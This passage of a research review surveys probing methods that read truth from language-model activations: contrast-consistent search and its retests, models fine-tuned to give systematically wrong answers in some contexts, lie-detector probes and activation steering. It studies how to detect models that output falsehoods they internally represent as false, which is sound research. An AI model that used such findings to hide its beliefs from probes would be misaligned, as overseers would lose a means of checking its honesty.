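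The dispute over "unsupervised" is partly about definitions. CCS is unsupervised in the sense that no human has to say which text in a pair is true. But someone has to know that exactly one of them is, and the experiments used correct labels to balance the datasets, to decide which group of answers counted as "Yes", and to choose the best prompt when testing CCS on small samples. Although these labels did not train the probe, nobody could have reproduced the published scores without them.

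Casper's complaint was about credit and communication. He did not say that the results were wrong, and he did not mention control tasks, amnesic probing or any other specific check.

### The replies

Casper's readers debated his overall criticism, but none of them discussed CCS. Several agreed with him. One saw the same insularity in safety research on learning human values. Another saw it in work on causality, where people kept citing a 2008 textbook and missed most of the later research.

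A missing citation is weak evidence that researchers didn't know the work, even in the community that Casper was describing. A reader suggested that the developers of causal scrubbing, a method for testing explanations of a network's behaviour, had overlooked closely related research on causal abstraction by Geiger, Icard and Potts. One of the developers answered that they had known this research well, considered their own work importantly different, and had forgotten to cite it.

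Other readers rejected his premise. One argued that reinventing things is often productive because people do not see all the consequences of what they have read, so a new framing can be a shortcut to ideas that people could already have reached but had not. The same reader added that working something out afresh teaches skills that reading the answer does not. Casper accepted that some reframing is useful but said that it can also do harm and that he saw no benefit in the cases he had listed.

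Another critic questioned whether missing citations were worth complaining about. The critic argued that academics often grumble that others haven't cited their favourite papers, that one can find a precursor for almost anything in hindsight, and that groups within a field normally use different words for the same thing. To support the complaint, Casper would have to show that someone had claimed a result as new when it was already in a particular earlier paper, or give a real example of confusion that reading the literature would have prevented. Casper replied that he was concerned about redundant and confusing research, not etiquette. He said that the terminology of superposition had confused him personally, and that the older work on entanglement had produced useful methods while the safety community's work had not.

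Casper's answer concerned superposition. He had not named a CCS experiment that Burns and colleagues would have run differently if they had read the probing literature, so he had not yet shown harm by his critic's standard. He could have pointed to the missing lower bound. It became clearer whether that omission mattered from March 2023 on, when other researchers began to retest CCS and found that it often picked up features other than truth.

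The closest any CCS author came to an answer was in an online discussion of the paper, where Burns and another researcher discussed the word "unsupervised". The other researcher said "contrastive" would be more precise, because the method depends on finding contrasting pairs. In general, finding them could be as hard as labelling the data, and it is easy here only because the questions have yes-or-no answers. Burns replied that he considered CCS both contrastive and unsupervised, and that yes-or-no questions captured the core of the difficulty. He wanted to avoid using human labels or the model's own outputs, since the outputs of a model trained on human text are predictions of what people would say. He did not discuss the probing literature, but he agreed that contrasts could also be used with supervision. As an example of earlier work, he gave the paper by Bolukbasi and colleagues, the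 only reference added in the March 2024 revision.

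## March to December 2023: retesting contrast-consistent search

In March 2023, a month after Casper's complaint, the AI safety researcher Fabien Roger published the first detailed retest of CCS, *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*. He thought the approach was promising but felt that readers were too enthusiastic about the results. Over the rest of the year, other researchers showed that simpler methods do about as well as CCS, and that CCS can find a random word or a fictional character's opinion instead of the truth. Several of these experiments resemble controls from NLP probing, but only Roger named the older method that his experiment resembled.

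### Random probes

Roger added the random baseline that Burns and colleagues had left out, using UnifiedQA and GPT-J. He scored untrained linear probes with random weights by the original rule, which reverses a probe's answers if its accuracy is below 50%. He kept only datasets on which a supervised probe reached at least 90% accuracy. On some of the easy ones, random probes averaged 75%.

Flipping scores below 50% explains only a little of this, since random guessing on 400 test questions would average about 52% after the flip. The rest must come from the activations, which differ enough between right and wrong answers that even a random direction captures some of the difference.

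One CCS author replied in the comments that they saw the result as further evidence that truth is prominent in the activations. They pointed out that going from 75% to 95% accuracy still cuts errors to a fifth. They doubted that random probes would do so well on most models and datasets, but agreed that future work should report them.

Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023) did report a random baseline in their NeurIPS workshop paper, *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*. It averaged 63.9%, and CCS averaged 71.1%. The author was right that 75% is not typical, but CCS's lead was also smaller here. CCS beat the random baseline by seven points, compared with 21 points if the baseline is taken to be 50%.

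This baseline serves as the lower bound that Belinkov recommends, though Roger does not mention Belinkov. Roger applied random probes to a trained network, which shows how much of a score comes from CCS. Zhang and Bowman instead trained probes on a random network to see how much comes from the network's training.

### Twenty directions instead of one

Roger also tested whether CCS finds the only good direction. Following an idea from the researcher Nora Belrose, he ran CCS repeatedly and required each new direction to be orthogonal (at right angles) to all previous ones, so that no probe could reuse an earlier direction. On UnifiedQA, with each probe trained on all the datasets together, accuracy was 92% for the first probe and 91% for the second, and it fell only slightly over 20 rounds.

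Roger's procedure is almost the same as iterative nullspace projection, the algorithm behind amnesic probing. Both repeatedly train a linear probe and remove its direction. Roger credits the older algorithm by its abbreviation, INLP, and describes it as the same procedure as his but with logistic regression in place of CCS.

The comparison holds for the geometry, since Elazar and colleagues had needed between 22 and 738 directions to erase a property from BERT. Someone who knew their results would not have expected a single CCS direction to capture all the relevant information. But Elazar and colleagues erased a property to see whether the model's behaviour changed, whereas Roger stopped after 20 rounds and measured only the probes' accuracy. His experiment therefore cannot show whether the model uses any of the 20 directions.

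Roger's 20 probes also don't show that the model has 20 different notions of truth. Roger concluded that there were many truth-like features and that it might be hard to tell which one corresponded to the model's beliefs. The CCS author objected that the probes might all sort statements in the same way. An example Roger gave in the comments supports this objection. Suppose every true statement has the activation (1, 1, …, 1) and every false one has (−1, −1, …, −1). Each coordinate is then a perfect classifier and is orthogonal to the others, but they all give the same answers. Roger's first two probes can't have disagreed much either. If one is wrong about 8% of a set of statements and the other about 9%, they disagree on at most 17%. They might still disagree more on text unlike the test data, but nobody had tested that.

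One direction, from the average activation of the false statements to that of the true ones, did contain everything a linear probe could use. Finding it requires labels. When Roger projected it out, the accuracy of both CCS and supervised probes fell to about 50%. A commenter reproduced the effect with artificial data and suspected that it came from linear algebra rather than from language models. Roger agreed that it was not specific to neural networks but said that it does not hold for every dataset.

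His results on the CCS loss are harder to reconcile with the consistency of truth, which Burns and colleagues had used to motivate the method. A probe that answers 0.4 to everything has a loss of 0.4² + (0.4 + 0.4 − 1)² = 0.20, and trained CCS probes sometimes had a higher loss than that on test data. They often rated both the "Yes" and the "No" version of a question as true, or both as false, and still got the answer right because they gave the correct version a higher probability.

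The CCS author replied that accuracy mattered more than loss. The author also thought the split between training and test data was less important for an unsupervised method, since one could always add the questions of interest to the training data. Another commenter pointed out that unsupervised learning papers usually have a test set. The author conceded that the figure of well-separated probabilities at the front of the CCS paper came from training data and that the paper had not said so.

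### Contrast pairs without the CCS losses

If the probes are often inconsistent, something other than consistency must explain their accuracy. In May 2023 Scott Emmons argued that the contrast pairs explain it. He pointed to the two clustering methods in the CCS paper, which nearly match CCS without using its losses. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) report that these methods reach 97–98% of CCS's performance and say that their own experiments largely agree.

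The simpler of the two methods, which splits the pairs along the direction in which their differences vary most, is called principal component analysis (PCA). Let *u* be the score of a "Yes" text along some direction and *v* the score of the matching "No" text. Normalisation gives both an average of zero, so

$$\text{Var}(u - v) = E[u^2] + E[v^2] - 2E[uv]$$

The first two terms are large when the scores are far from zero, which is a kind of confidence. The last term increases the total when *u* and *v* have opposite signs, which is a kind of consistency. PCA finds the direction that maximizes the total, so it favors much the same properties as CCS. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, made this point on its blog. Emmons's observation therefore shows that the special losses add little once the pairs are in place, but consistency may still play a part.

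Fry and colleagues tried a different replacement, the Midpoint-Displacement loss. At one setting it produced a probe with nearly the same weights as CCS. At a better setting it averaged 75.6%, ahead of PCA at 73.1% and CCS at 71.1%, but they needed labels to tune the setting, and CCS was invented to avoid using labels. Farquhar and colleagues add that the improved probes' outputs clustered around 0.5, which makes it doubtful that they can be read as probabilities of truth.

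I would not call any of this a rediscovered probing control.

Machine learning researchers routinely compare rival methods in this way. The nearest precedent is the gender direction of Bolukbasi and colleagues, who also applied PCA to differences between paired items. Emmons discussed this precedent at length.

Other retests looked at the labels CCS still needed. In *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang used the logic of "and" to make the method fully unsupervised, much as Burns and colleagues had sketched in their appendix. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* reports that CCS can fail when the right answers in the training data are not evenly split, because its normalisation relies on an even split.

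### Four questions and four coin tosses

Roger and Emmons questioned how much CCS adds. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research disputed the claim that its losses single out knowledge at all. They proved that any way of assigning yes or no to a set of questions can reach a CCS loss of zero.

In a hypothetical example, a coin toss assigns each of four questions a 1 for heads or a 0 for tails. A probe then outputs that number for the question's "Yes" text and the other number for its "No" text.

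| Question | Right answer | Coin | Probe on "Yes" text | Probe on "No" text | Consistency loss | Confidence loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes (1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | (0 − (1 − 1))² = 0 | 0² = 0 |
| Is Paris in Spain? | No (0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | (0 − (1 − 1))² = 0 | 0² = 0 |
| Is seven even? | No (0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | (1 − (1 − 0))² = 0 | 0² = 0 |
| Is ice colder than steam? | Yes (1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | (1 − (1 − 0))² = 0 | 0² = 0 |

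The probe is perfectly consistent and confident, but it is right about only two of the four questions. The coins can fall in 16 ways, all of which give a loss of zero. One matches the right answers and another is their exact opposite, which the scoring rule would flip, but the loss can't be used to distinguish these two from the other 14.

A second theorem covers probes that are less than certain. If a probe gives the "Yes" text 0.9 and the "No" text 0.2, replacing each number by one minus itself gives 0.1 and 0.8, which reverses the answer. The consistency loss stays at 0.01, but the original confidence loss falls from 0.04 to 0.01 because it rewards only outputs near 0. Farquhar and colleagues saw no justification for this asymmetry and used a symmetric version that also rewards outputs near 1, under which both probes have a confidence loss of 0.01. With the symmetric version, one can reverse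 the answers to any selection of questions without changing the total loss.

The proofs have a limit, which Farquhar and colleagues state. They show that such a probe exists as a mathematical function. CCS uses a linear probe, which may be unable to represent the coin tosses, and even if it can, training may not arrive at them. (A sigmoid also never outputs exactly 0 or 1, but it can come as close as one likes.)

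The protection this gives depends on the amount of data. GPT-J's activations have 4,096 dimensions, and 600 contrast pairs make only 1,200 texts. With more dimensions than texts, a linear probe can usually fit almost any labelling of its training texts, even a random one. But it cannot predict random labels for new questions better than chance, because the activations contain no information about those labels. On test data, the serious alternatives to truth are therefore other features that the model represents.

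### Random words and Alice's opinions

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether CCS would pick up such competing features by deliberately introducing some. They used three of the original datasets and three models: T5, an instruction-tuned T5, and the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. They also ran PCA and *k*-means clustering, and followed Roger in using random probes as a minimum baseline. They trained each method with 50 random seeds.

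In the simplest experiment, they added a random word, "Banana" or "Shed", to the end of each film review prompt, using the same word for both texts in a pair. On Chinchilla, every unsupervised method fell to 50% accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones. PCA and *k*-means sorted the prompts by their last word instead. CCS's results varied by seed, and for a substantial number of seeds it separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

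A direction that only detects "Banana" could not have done this, because it would give both texts in a pair the same score and the consistency loss would penalise it. The probe needs a direction along which "positive" scores high before one word and low before the other, so the model must represent the combination of label and word. This makes the result more surprising than it looks, but also narrower, because CCS picks up a prominent feature only if it changes sign within the pair.

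The next experiment replaced "banana" with an opinion, because the word is unlikely to appear in real data. The prompt introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and included her view of the review, which the researchers had chosen at random. The unsupervised methods then predicted Alice's view rather than the review's sentiment, and the CCS results no longer split by random seed. With the instruction-trained T5, this happened only when the prompt repeated Alice's view several times. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may have tracked what Alice thought, or only whether the two occurrences of "positive" or "negative" in the prompt matched.

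That second explanation doesn't work for the third experiment, where Alice gives no opinion on the text. The task was to choose the topic of a passage, and earlier examples in the prompt showed Alice answering wrongly whenever the topic was a company, because she dislikes capitalism. On Chinchilla, almost half the CCS probes gave the wrong answer about companies, as Alice would have, but did well on other topics. PCA and *k*-means mostly stayed accurate, and so did all the methods on the instruction-trained T5. Farquhar and colleagues report every seed, whereas Burns and colleagues kept only the lowest-loss probe of ten, so the failure rate of CCS as Burns and colleagues used it could differ. Still, the theorems give no reason to expect the lowest-loss probe to be the one that tracks truth.

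A fourth experiment, with no planted feature, used questions about common misconceptions. Telling Chinchilla to interpret each question literally made the probes more accurate, especially PCA and *k*-means, though the differences were less systematic on the other models. The instruction should not matter much if a method detects what the model knows. Without labels, a researcher also could not tell which prompt was better.

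Farquhar and colleagues also found that CCS and PCA agree more often than expected from their accuracies. They say PCA ignores the consistency structure entirely, and infer that future methods built on other principles may share the same faults. But PCA on contrast pairs also rewards consistency, as the equation for the variance of a difference shows, and this weakens their inference. Their better argument about future methods is that a model trained on human text is likely to represent what various people believe. These beliefs are as consistent as knowledge, so further consistency requirements would not exclude them.

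Farquhar and colleagues offer the planted features as sanity checks for later methods. Their "Banana" experiment looks a lot like Hewitt and Liang's control task, since both give every item a random label and test whether the probe can recover it. But Hewitt and Liang train the probe on the random labels, which appear nowhere in the text, so the probe can only succeed by memorising them, and the task measures its capacity. Farquhar and colleagues write the label into the text and never train the probe to predict it, so if the probe recovers the label, the method has found the planted feature instead of the intended one. A low-capacity probe passes the control task but can still fail the sanity check, as the linear CCS probe did.

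### Models with a quirk

Planted features show that CCS can go wrong, but not how well probes recover the truth from a model that gives false answers, which is the case that motivated the research. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) tested this case by fine-tuning eight language models on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 models. These were trained to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a particular kind of mistake when the name was "Bob". For example, the mistake in addition problems was to accept a sum whose first digit was one too high.

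The main test was to train a probe on Alice's easy questions and try it on Bob's hard ones. Mallen and colleagues scored probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true item above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing. They then converted this into the share of a gap:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{AUROC} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

A probe that reproduces Bob's mistakes scores 0.53 on average, which is the floor, and the ceiling is 0.87, the score in Alice's contexts of a probe trained on correct labels.

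| Probe | Trained on | Gap recovered on Bob's hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | Alice's easy questions | 0.75 |
| Difference in means | Alice's easy questions | 0.69 |
| CCS | Alice's easy questions | 0.54 |
| PCA on contrast pairs | Alice's easy questions | 0.54 |
| CCS | All questions | 0.15 |
| PCA on contrast pairs | All questions | 0.36 |

When training and testing both included easy and hard questions, the best supervised probe recovered 89%. These results are encouraging for research on latent knowledge, because the probes mostly gave the right answer in Bob's contexts without having been trained on them.

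The results are less encouraging for CCS. Its advantage is that it needs no labels, so it can be trained on questions nobody can answer, but when Mallen and colleagues trained it on such questions, it recovered only 15% of the gap. They conclude that being unsupervised brought no direct benefit. Farquhar and colleagues' experiments suggest that CCS may have done poorly because Bob's contexts add a second consistent feature, what Bob would say, but Mallen and colleagues did not test this. CCS was also sensitive to prompt wording. On one model, Mistral 7B, varying the wording lowered its score from 0.67 to −0.01, while logistic regression on contrast pairs fell from 0.87 to 0.83.

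CCS did have one advantage. Supervised probes on later layers sometimes switched to predicting Bob's answers, but CCS rarely did. If CCS worked well on Alice's questions, it usually worked on Bob's.

The design uses data that separates the truth from the model's output, two things that normally go together. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy had earlier built control datasets that similarly separated the presence of a property from its usefulness for the task.

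An appendix comes closer to amnesic probing. Mallen and colleagues changed the activations along a probe's direction *w* and watched the model's answers:

$$h' = h - 2\langle h - \mu_h, w\rangle w$$

Without the 2, this would remove the component along *w*, as amnesic probing does. With it, the activation moves to the opposite side of the average, at the same distance, so an activation that pointed towards "true" now points towards "false". Directions from the difference in means affected the output much more than those from logistic regression. Mallen and colleagues describe no matching intervention along random directions, the control that kept Elazar and colleagues from overrating dependency labels. It would have been useful because every intervention in early layers reduced the model to guessing, and Mallen and colleagues suspect that these interventions had simply pushed the activations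 outside their normal range.

### What the retests cite

None of the three papers cites control tasks, information-theoretic probing or amnesic probing. Fry and colleagues list 15 references, none of them from the probing literature. Farquhar and colleagues cite Alain and Bengio once, for the word "probes". They also cite a 2022 paper that clusters BERT's activations and a 2023 method for probes that express uncertainty, but as examples of finding latent information or knowledge, not for their discussion of how to interpret a probe.

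Mallen and colleagues cite Alain and Bengio in the same way. They also use LEACE, a 2023 method for erasing whatever a linear probe could find, to remove the difference between texts ending in "True" and "False". Shauli Ravfogel, who worked on iterative nullspace projection and amnesic probing, co-wrote the LEACE paper. Mallen and colleagues thus use a successor to iterative nullspace projection without citing the original method, and they use it to clean data rather than to test what information the model uses.

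| Paper | Date and version checked | Diagnostic classifiers | Control tasks | Information-theoretic probing | Amnesic probing | Comparable check run | Omission raised in a public review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fry and colleagues | November 2023; first version | Absent (Alain and Bengio also absent) | Absent | Absent | Absent | Yes: random baseline | No public review found |
| Farquhar and colleagues | December 2023; second version | Absent (Alain and Bengio named) | Absent | Absent | Absent | Yes: random probes, planted features | No public review found |
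| Mallen and colleagues | December 2023; revision with references from 2024 | Absent (Alain and Bengio named) | Absent | Absent | Absent (LEACE used for another purpose) | Yes: random probes, interventions on activations | Not checked |

The retesters did cite each other. Farquhar and colleagues cite forum posts by Roger, Emmons and Robert Huben, as well as Fry and colleagues' paper from the month before, and Mallen and colleagues cite Roger and Emmons. This fits Casper's description of a group that follows its own forum and looks beyond it less often. It also means that Roger's random baseline spread quickly and independently of Belinkov's review.

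### Would the older controls have exposed the problem?

Casper's critic had asked for an example of a mistake that reading the literature would have prevented, and the missing random baseline is a fair one. Belinkov's review recommends a lower bound, the experiment is very easy to run, and it changes how impressive 71% looks. But including such a baseline is also ordinary good practice, and Roger noticed it was missing within three months.

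Uniqueness is a weaker example. Burns had suggested in a post that a model would have only a few truth-like features, so a little extra information would be enough to identify its beliefs. Had he worked with iterative nullspace projection, he would have known that one direction seldom holds all the information about a property. But he still would not have known whether the remaining directions represent different features or the same one repeatedly, and his hypothesis was about the number of features.

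Control tasks would not have helped with the central problem, because CCS is trained without labels that it could memorise. If anyone had worked out how to build a control task for whole sentences, it could have tested the supervised probe that Burns and colleagues used as an upper bound, but not CCS itself.

Amnesic probing might even have misled them. Removing the CCS direction from UnifiedQA leaves nearly all the information about truth in place, so the model's answers might not change even if it relies on that information. The CCS author agreed with Roger that the method was ill-suited to such experiments. A probe could also pass the test without tracking truth. If a model copies Alice's opinion and the probe finds the feature that represents it, erasing that feature would change the model's answers.

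The most relevant warnings are more general. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy had shown that a network can encode properties its task does not require, and Belinkov had cautioned that a dataset represents a property only imperfectly. Someone who took both warnings seriously would have expected the activations to encode many properties besides truth, some of them correlated with the right answers, and might have added a distracting feature to see how it affected CCS. Schouten and Bloem (2025) rewrote CCS so that a formula gives the solution without training, and found that it still fails when the data do not isolate a single contrasting feature.

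These warnings assume a supervised probe. Researchers use labels to specify the property such a probe should find, then ask whether the probe learned it by itself and whether the model uses it. CCS has no labels, so researchers must first ask which property the probe has found. The closest precedent that Farquhar and colleagues named came from outside NLP. Locatello and colleagues (2019) had concluded that one apparently cannot identify disentangled representations, in which each part stands for one underlying factor, without some supervision.

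## 2023: truth classifiers, truth directions and lie detectors

Using labeled data is one remedy when nobody can say which property an unsupervised probe has found. Several researchers returned to it in 2023, while others were still retesting CCS. They collected statements that are plainly true or false and used ordinary supervised probes to tell the two apart. Five papers on such probes appeared between April and November, along with a sixth that tried to detect lying using only the model's answers.

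These papers are a better test of Casper's complaint than CCS was. A supervised probe for truth works exactly like a supervised probe for parts of speech, so the older warnings about probing apply almost unchanged.

### A classifier for six topics

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, begin with a guess that language models may track whether a sentence is true because this helps them predict what comes next. For example, a correction is more likely to follow a false sentence such as "The sun orbits the Earth" than a true one. A model may still write falsehoods because it commits to one word at a time, and few true endings are left once it has written "Pluto is the smallest". Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, gave the guess some support. They trained a one-layer toy model on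 text in which true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false statements near other false ones. The model learned to separate true from false statements linearly, which improved its predictions of later words.

Azaria and Mitchell built 6,084 labelled statements on six topics to train a classifier. For five topics, they filled in sentences from tables of facts. The value in hydrogen's own row gives the true statement "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and a value from another row gives the false statement "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". For the sixth, scientific facts, they asked ChatGPT for well-known facts and their opposites, and two people checked the results.

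The classifier takes the activations of one layer as input, 4,096 numbers per sentence. It is an MLP with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, about 1.09 million weights in total, and was trained on roughly 5,000 sentences. Given Hewitt and Liang's results for MLPs, it is unclear how much of the score came from the probe itself.

Azaria and Mitchell partly answered this without raising it. They always trained on five topics and tested on the sixth, and facts memorised about companies are no help with animals. They also trained an identical classifier on BERT's vectors for the same sentences. If the MLP could work out truth from any reasonable encoding of the words, it should have succeeded there too. These are the results for the model OPT-6.7b, in percent:

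| Method | Cities | Inventions | Elements | Animals | Companies | Facts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on OPT, layer 20 | 81.3 | 72.7 | 62.0 | 60.6 | 81.2 | 68.2 | 71.0 |
| Classifier on OPT, last layer | 78.0 | 57.0 | 57.6 | 60.2 | 69.3 | 65.0 | 64.5 |
| Same classifier on BERT | 53.6 | 55.4 | 56.5 | 52.3 | 55.3 | 53.0 | 54.3 |
| Asking OPT, with five examples | 54.2 | 48.0 | 56.8 | 56.4 | 55.4 | 51.5 | 53.7 |

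The gap of nearly 17 points between OPT and BERT is good evidence that the accuracy did not come entirely from the MLP. BERT is an imperfect control, though, because it may encode fewer facts. An untrained copy of OPT, as in Zhang and Bowman, would have been a better one. The headline figure of 71% is the average for the best of five layers, and accuracy varied widely by topic, with animals and elements only about ten points above guessing. On a second model, LLaMA2-7b, the average reached 83%.

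Azaria and Mitchell say that their classifier improves on a model's own answers by nearly twenty points, compared with about four for CCS. But the two figures come from different datasets and models, and their classifier learns from correct labels, which Burns and colleagues had set out to avoid using.

They draw a stronger conclusion from the held-out topics, which is that a classifier that must work on an unfamiliar topic has to extract what the model itself believes, because it can't rely on patterns specific to the topics it has seen. Problems with this inference soon emerged.

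### The word "not"

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann tested the classifier on new kinds of statement. According to Marks and Tegmark's *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), they found that it failed to generalise in basic ways, for instance to statements containing the word "not". Marks and Tegmark add that CCS probes have similar problems, especially on models that write text from left to right.

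A classifier could pass a test on six topics and fail on negation if it detects whether two things are associated, as Paris and France are, rather than whether a statement is true.

| Statement | True? | Do the two places go together? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is in Poland | No | No |
| Paris is not in France | No | Yes |
| Paris is not in Poland | Yes | No |

This classifier would get the top two rows right and the bottom two wrong. Azaria and Mitchell built most of their data from statements like the top two. The examples they print are all affirmative, whatever the topic, so testing on a held-out topic can't distinguish a classifier that detects truth from one that detects association.

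Marks and Tegmark measured how closely the truth of a statement correlates with the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to its text. The correlation was 0.85 for statements that place a city in a country and −0.63 for the same statements with "not". For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", the model rates "France" as the most likely country. For translations of Spanish words, the correlation was 0.95 without "not" and −0.89 with it.

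Azaria and Mitchell argued that a sentence's probability is only a weak sign of its truth because it also depends on the sentence's length and the frequency of its words. They compared their classifier with a method that corrects for both by comparing how probable a statement is after "It is true that" and after "It is false that". That method averaged 56% accuracy. Their classifier did better, but it could still rely on probability or something related, such as association. Testing for this requires data in which truth isn't correlated with the other signal.

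Belinkov's review recommends this for properties of sentences, with the control datasets of Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy as its example. The review doesn't mention truth or negation, but anyone following its advice would have had to ask what else distinguishes the true sentences from the false ones, and adding "not" to a template takes very little work. This case is closer to what Casper's critic had asked for than the missing random baseline for CCS, because here the omission undermined a stated conclusion.

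### Moving the activations of attention heads

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Kenneth Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) aimed to read a model's activations and also change what it writes, using a method that works on individual attention heads. (This is a different Li from the one who wrote *Probing via Prompting*.) They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that can lead people and models to repeat popular misconceptions.

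1. Pair each question with each of its true and false answers, which gives 5,918 labelled pairs, and store every head's output at the last token of each pair.
2. Train one linear probe per head on four fifths of the pairs and measure its accuracy on the rest.
3. Choose the *K* heads with the most accurate probes.
4. As the model writes, shift the output of each chosen head in the "true" direction, and repeat this for every new token.

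For each chosen head *h*, the last step amounts to

$$z_h' = z_h + \alpha\,\sigma_h\,\theta_h$$

Here *z_h* is the head's output for the current token, and *z_h*′ is the shifted version that the model uses instead. The added term is a fixed vector with direction θ, where σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along θ and α sets the strength. The method does not shift the other heads' outputs. After trying various settings, Li and colleagues chose 48 heads and a strength of 15.

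Probes on most attention heads did no better than chance, which Li and colleagues put at 50%, but the best, in the 14th layer of LLaMA-7B, reached 83.3% accuracy. Questions have on average 3.2 true answers and 4.1 false ones, so a probe that always answered "false" would score about 56%. This higher baseline matters little for the best head but more for the weak ones.

They also report that the probe is 40 points more accurate than the model's own answers, and treat this as a sign that the model "knows" more than its answers show. The comparison favors the probe, because guessing would correctly sort about half of the given answers into true and false, whereas a model that has to write an answer from scratch has no such baseline.

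In their most useful experiment, Li and colleagues compared the effects of shifting the heads' activations along four directions: a random one, the one that CCS finds, the probe's own weights, and the line from the average false activation to the average true one. They tuned the strength of the shift separately for each direction. The main score counts only answers that are both true and informative, because a model that always answered "I have no comment" would never say anything false.

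| Direction of the shift | True and informative (%) | True (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No shift | 30.5 | 31.6 |
| Random | 31.2 | 32.3 |
| CCS | 33.4 | 34.7 |
| Probe weights | 34.8 | 36.3 |
| Difference in means | 42.3 | 45.1 |

The random direction is a control, like random removal in the work of Elazar and colleagues, and shows how much an arbitrary disturbance of the same kind achieves. It achieves almost nothing, so the effect depends on which direction is used. The probe's direction improves on the random one by only 3.6 points, while the difference in means improves on it by 11.1. A direction can therefore be good for telling true answers from false ones but poor for changing what the model writes. Elazar and colleagues had found a similar mismatch when they compared properties, since probe accuracy did not predict which properties BERT relied on.

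The method raised the score of Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, from 32.5% to 65.1%. On plain LLaMA-7B, with 5% of the questions for training, it reached 43.5%, but putting some examples in the prompt reached 49.5% without changing the activations. Combining the two gave 51.4%.

It is less clear what the direction represents. TruthfulQA tests whether a model resists misconceptions, and greater caution in general would improve its score. A stronger shift did make the model answer "I have no comment" more often. But directions learned from TruthfulQA also raised accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, from 35.7% to 40.2%, and caution alone shouldn't help a model choose the right option.

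Like Roger, whom they cite, Li and colleagues trained a second probe at right angles to the first. It did better than chance, and they concluded that truth occupies a subspace rather than a single direction. The objection to Roger's 20 directions applies here too, since the second probe may be detecting the same feature as the first.

Belinkov's review describes what is probably the closest precedent, an experiment in which Giulianelli and colleagues nudged a model's activations. Li and colleagues cite the review but trace the idea of changing activations to methods for controlling generated text. They wanted to settle whether the directions CCS finds play a causal role in the model or are merely correlated with truth, which the CCS paper had left open.

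### Directions that survive a change of subject

Marks and Tegmark started from the failure on negation. They wrote datasets of simple statements and paired several of them with opposites. One dataset contains statements that one number is larger than another, and its opposite uses "smaller" instead. They also joined statements about cities with "and" and "or". Another dataset, "likely", contains no factual claims, only snippets of text that end in either the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely. A probe trained on it learns to recognise plausible text.

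They tested which activations to use before training any probes. They ran the model on a true statement, "The city of Toronto is in Canada", and saved its activations. Then they ran it on the false statement about Chicago and replaced one activation at a time with the saved one, to see which replacements moved the model's answer from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". Replacements on the statement's last word and full stop had a strong effect, so they took the activations for their probes from there.

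The study compares CCS and logistic regression with what Marks and Tegmark call mass-mean probing, which uses the difference in means:

$$\theta_{\text{mm}} = \mu^+ - \mu^-, \qquad p_{\text{mm}}(x) = \sigma(\theta_{\text{mm}}^\top x)$$

where μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the average activations of true and false statements. Their reason for it is that logistic regression looks for the best dividing line, which need not be at right angles to the feature of interest. If some other feature varies in the data and overlaps with the truth direction, logistic regression tilts away from it. The difference in means does not tilt in this way.

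On LLaMA-2 13B and 70B, every kind of probe trained on the "larger" and "smaller" statements scored above 95% on translations of Spanish words. Vocabulary is unlikely to explain this result, because the two datasets share neither subject nor sentence structure. Adding negated statements about cities to the training data helped mainly with negated translations, as one would expect if the earlier probes had failed because their training data had no negation.

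Probes trained on "likely" text did well on translations, where truth and plausibility nearly coincide, but worse than chance on some datasets where the two conflict. The larger models therefore represent something about truth beyond plausibility.

How true and false statements separate also depends on the model's size and the layer. In the 13-billion-parameter model, they separated in opposite directions for "larger" and "smaller" comparisons, but in the 70-billion-parameter model they separated in the same direction. Within the smaller model, the directions for statements about cities and for their negations were opposite in early layers, then at right angles, and finally aligned in later layers. Marks and Tegmark suggest that early layers represent something like close association and later ones a more abstract feature. If so, whether a classifier fails on negated statements could depend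 on the choice of model and layer.

They concede that their simple statements cannot separate what is true from what is commonly believed. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight earlier probes on a related distinction, using 8,916 responses from models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the probes failed, particularly when right and wrong answers came from the same character. They recommend training data in which truth is not correlated with other concepts, which is close to the advice Belinkov gave five years earlier.

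### Adding a direction and removing one

Marks and Tegmark then asked whether the model uses the directions. They gave it two labelled examples and a statement about a Spanish word, and recorded the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE" as its next token. For false statements they added the probe's direction to the activations at the end of the sentence, scaled so that the probe would take an average false statement for an average true one. The effect is

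$$\text{NIE} = \frac{PD_*^- - PD^-}{PD^+ - PD^-}$$

where *PD*⁺ and *PD*⁻ are the average differences in probability for true and false statements, and the star marks the value after the shift. Suppose the average is 0.8 for true statements and −0.8 for false ones, and the shift raises the false ones to 0.4. The effect is then 1.2/1.6, or 0.75. An effect of 1 means that the model labels false statements as true with as much confidence as it does real truths. For true statements they subtracted the direction and calculated the reverse.

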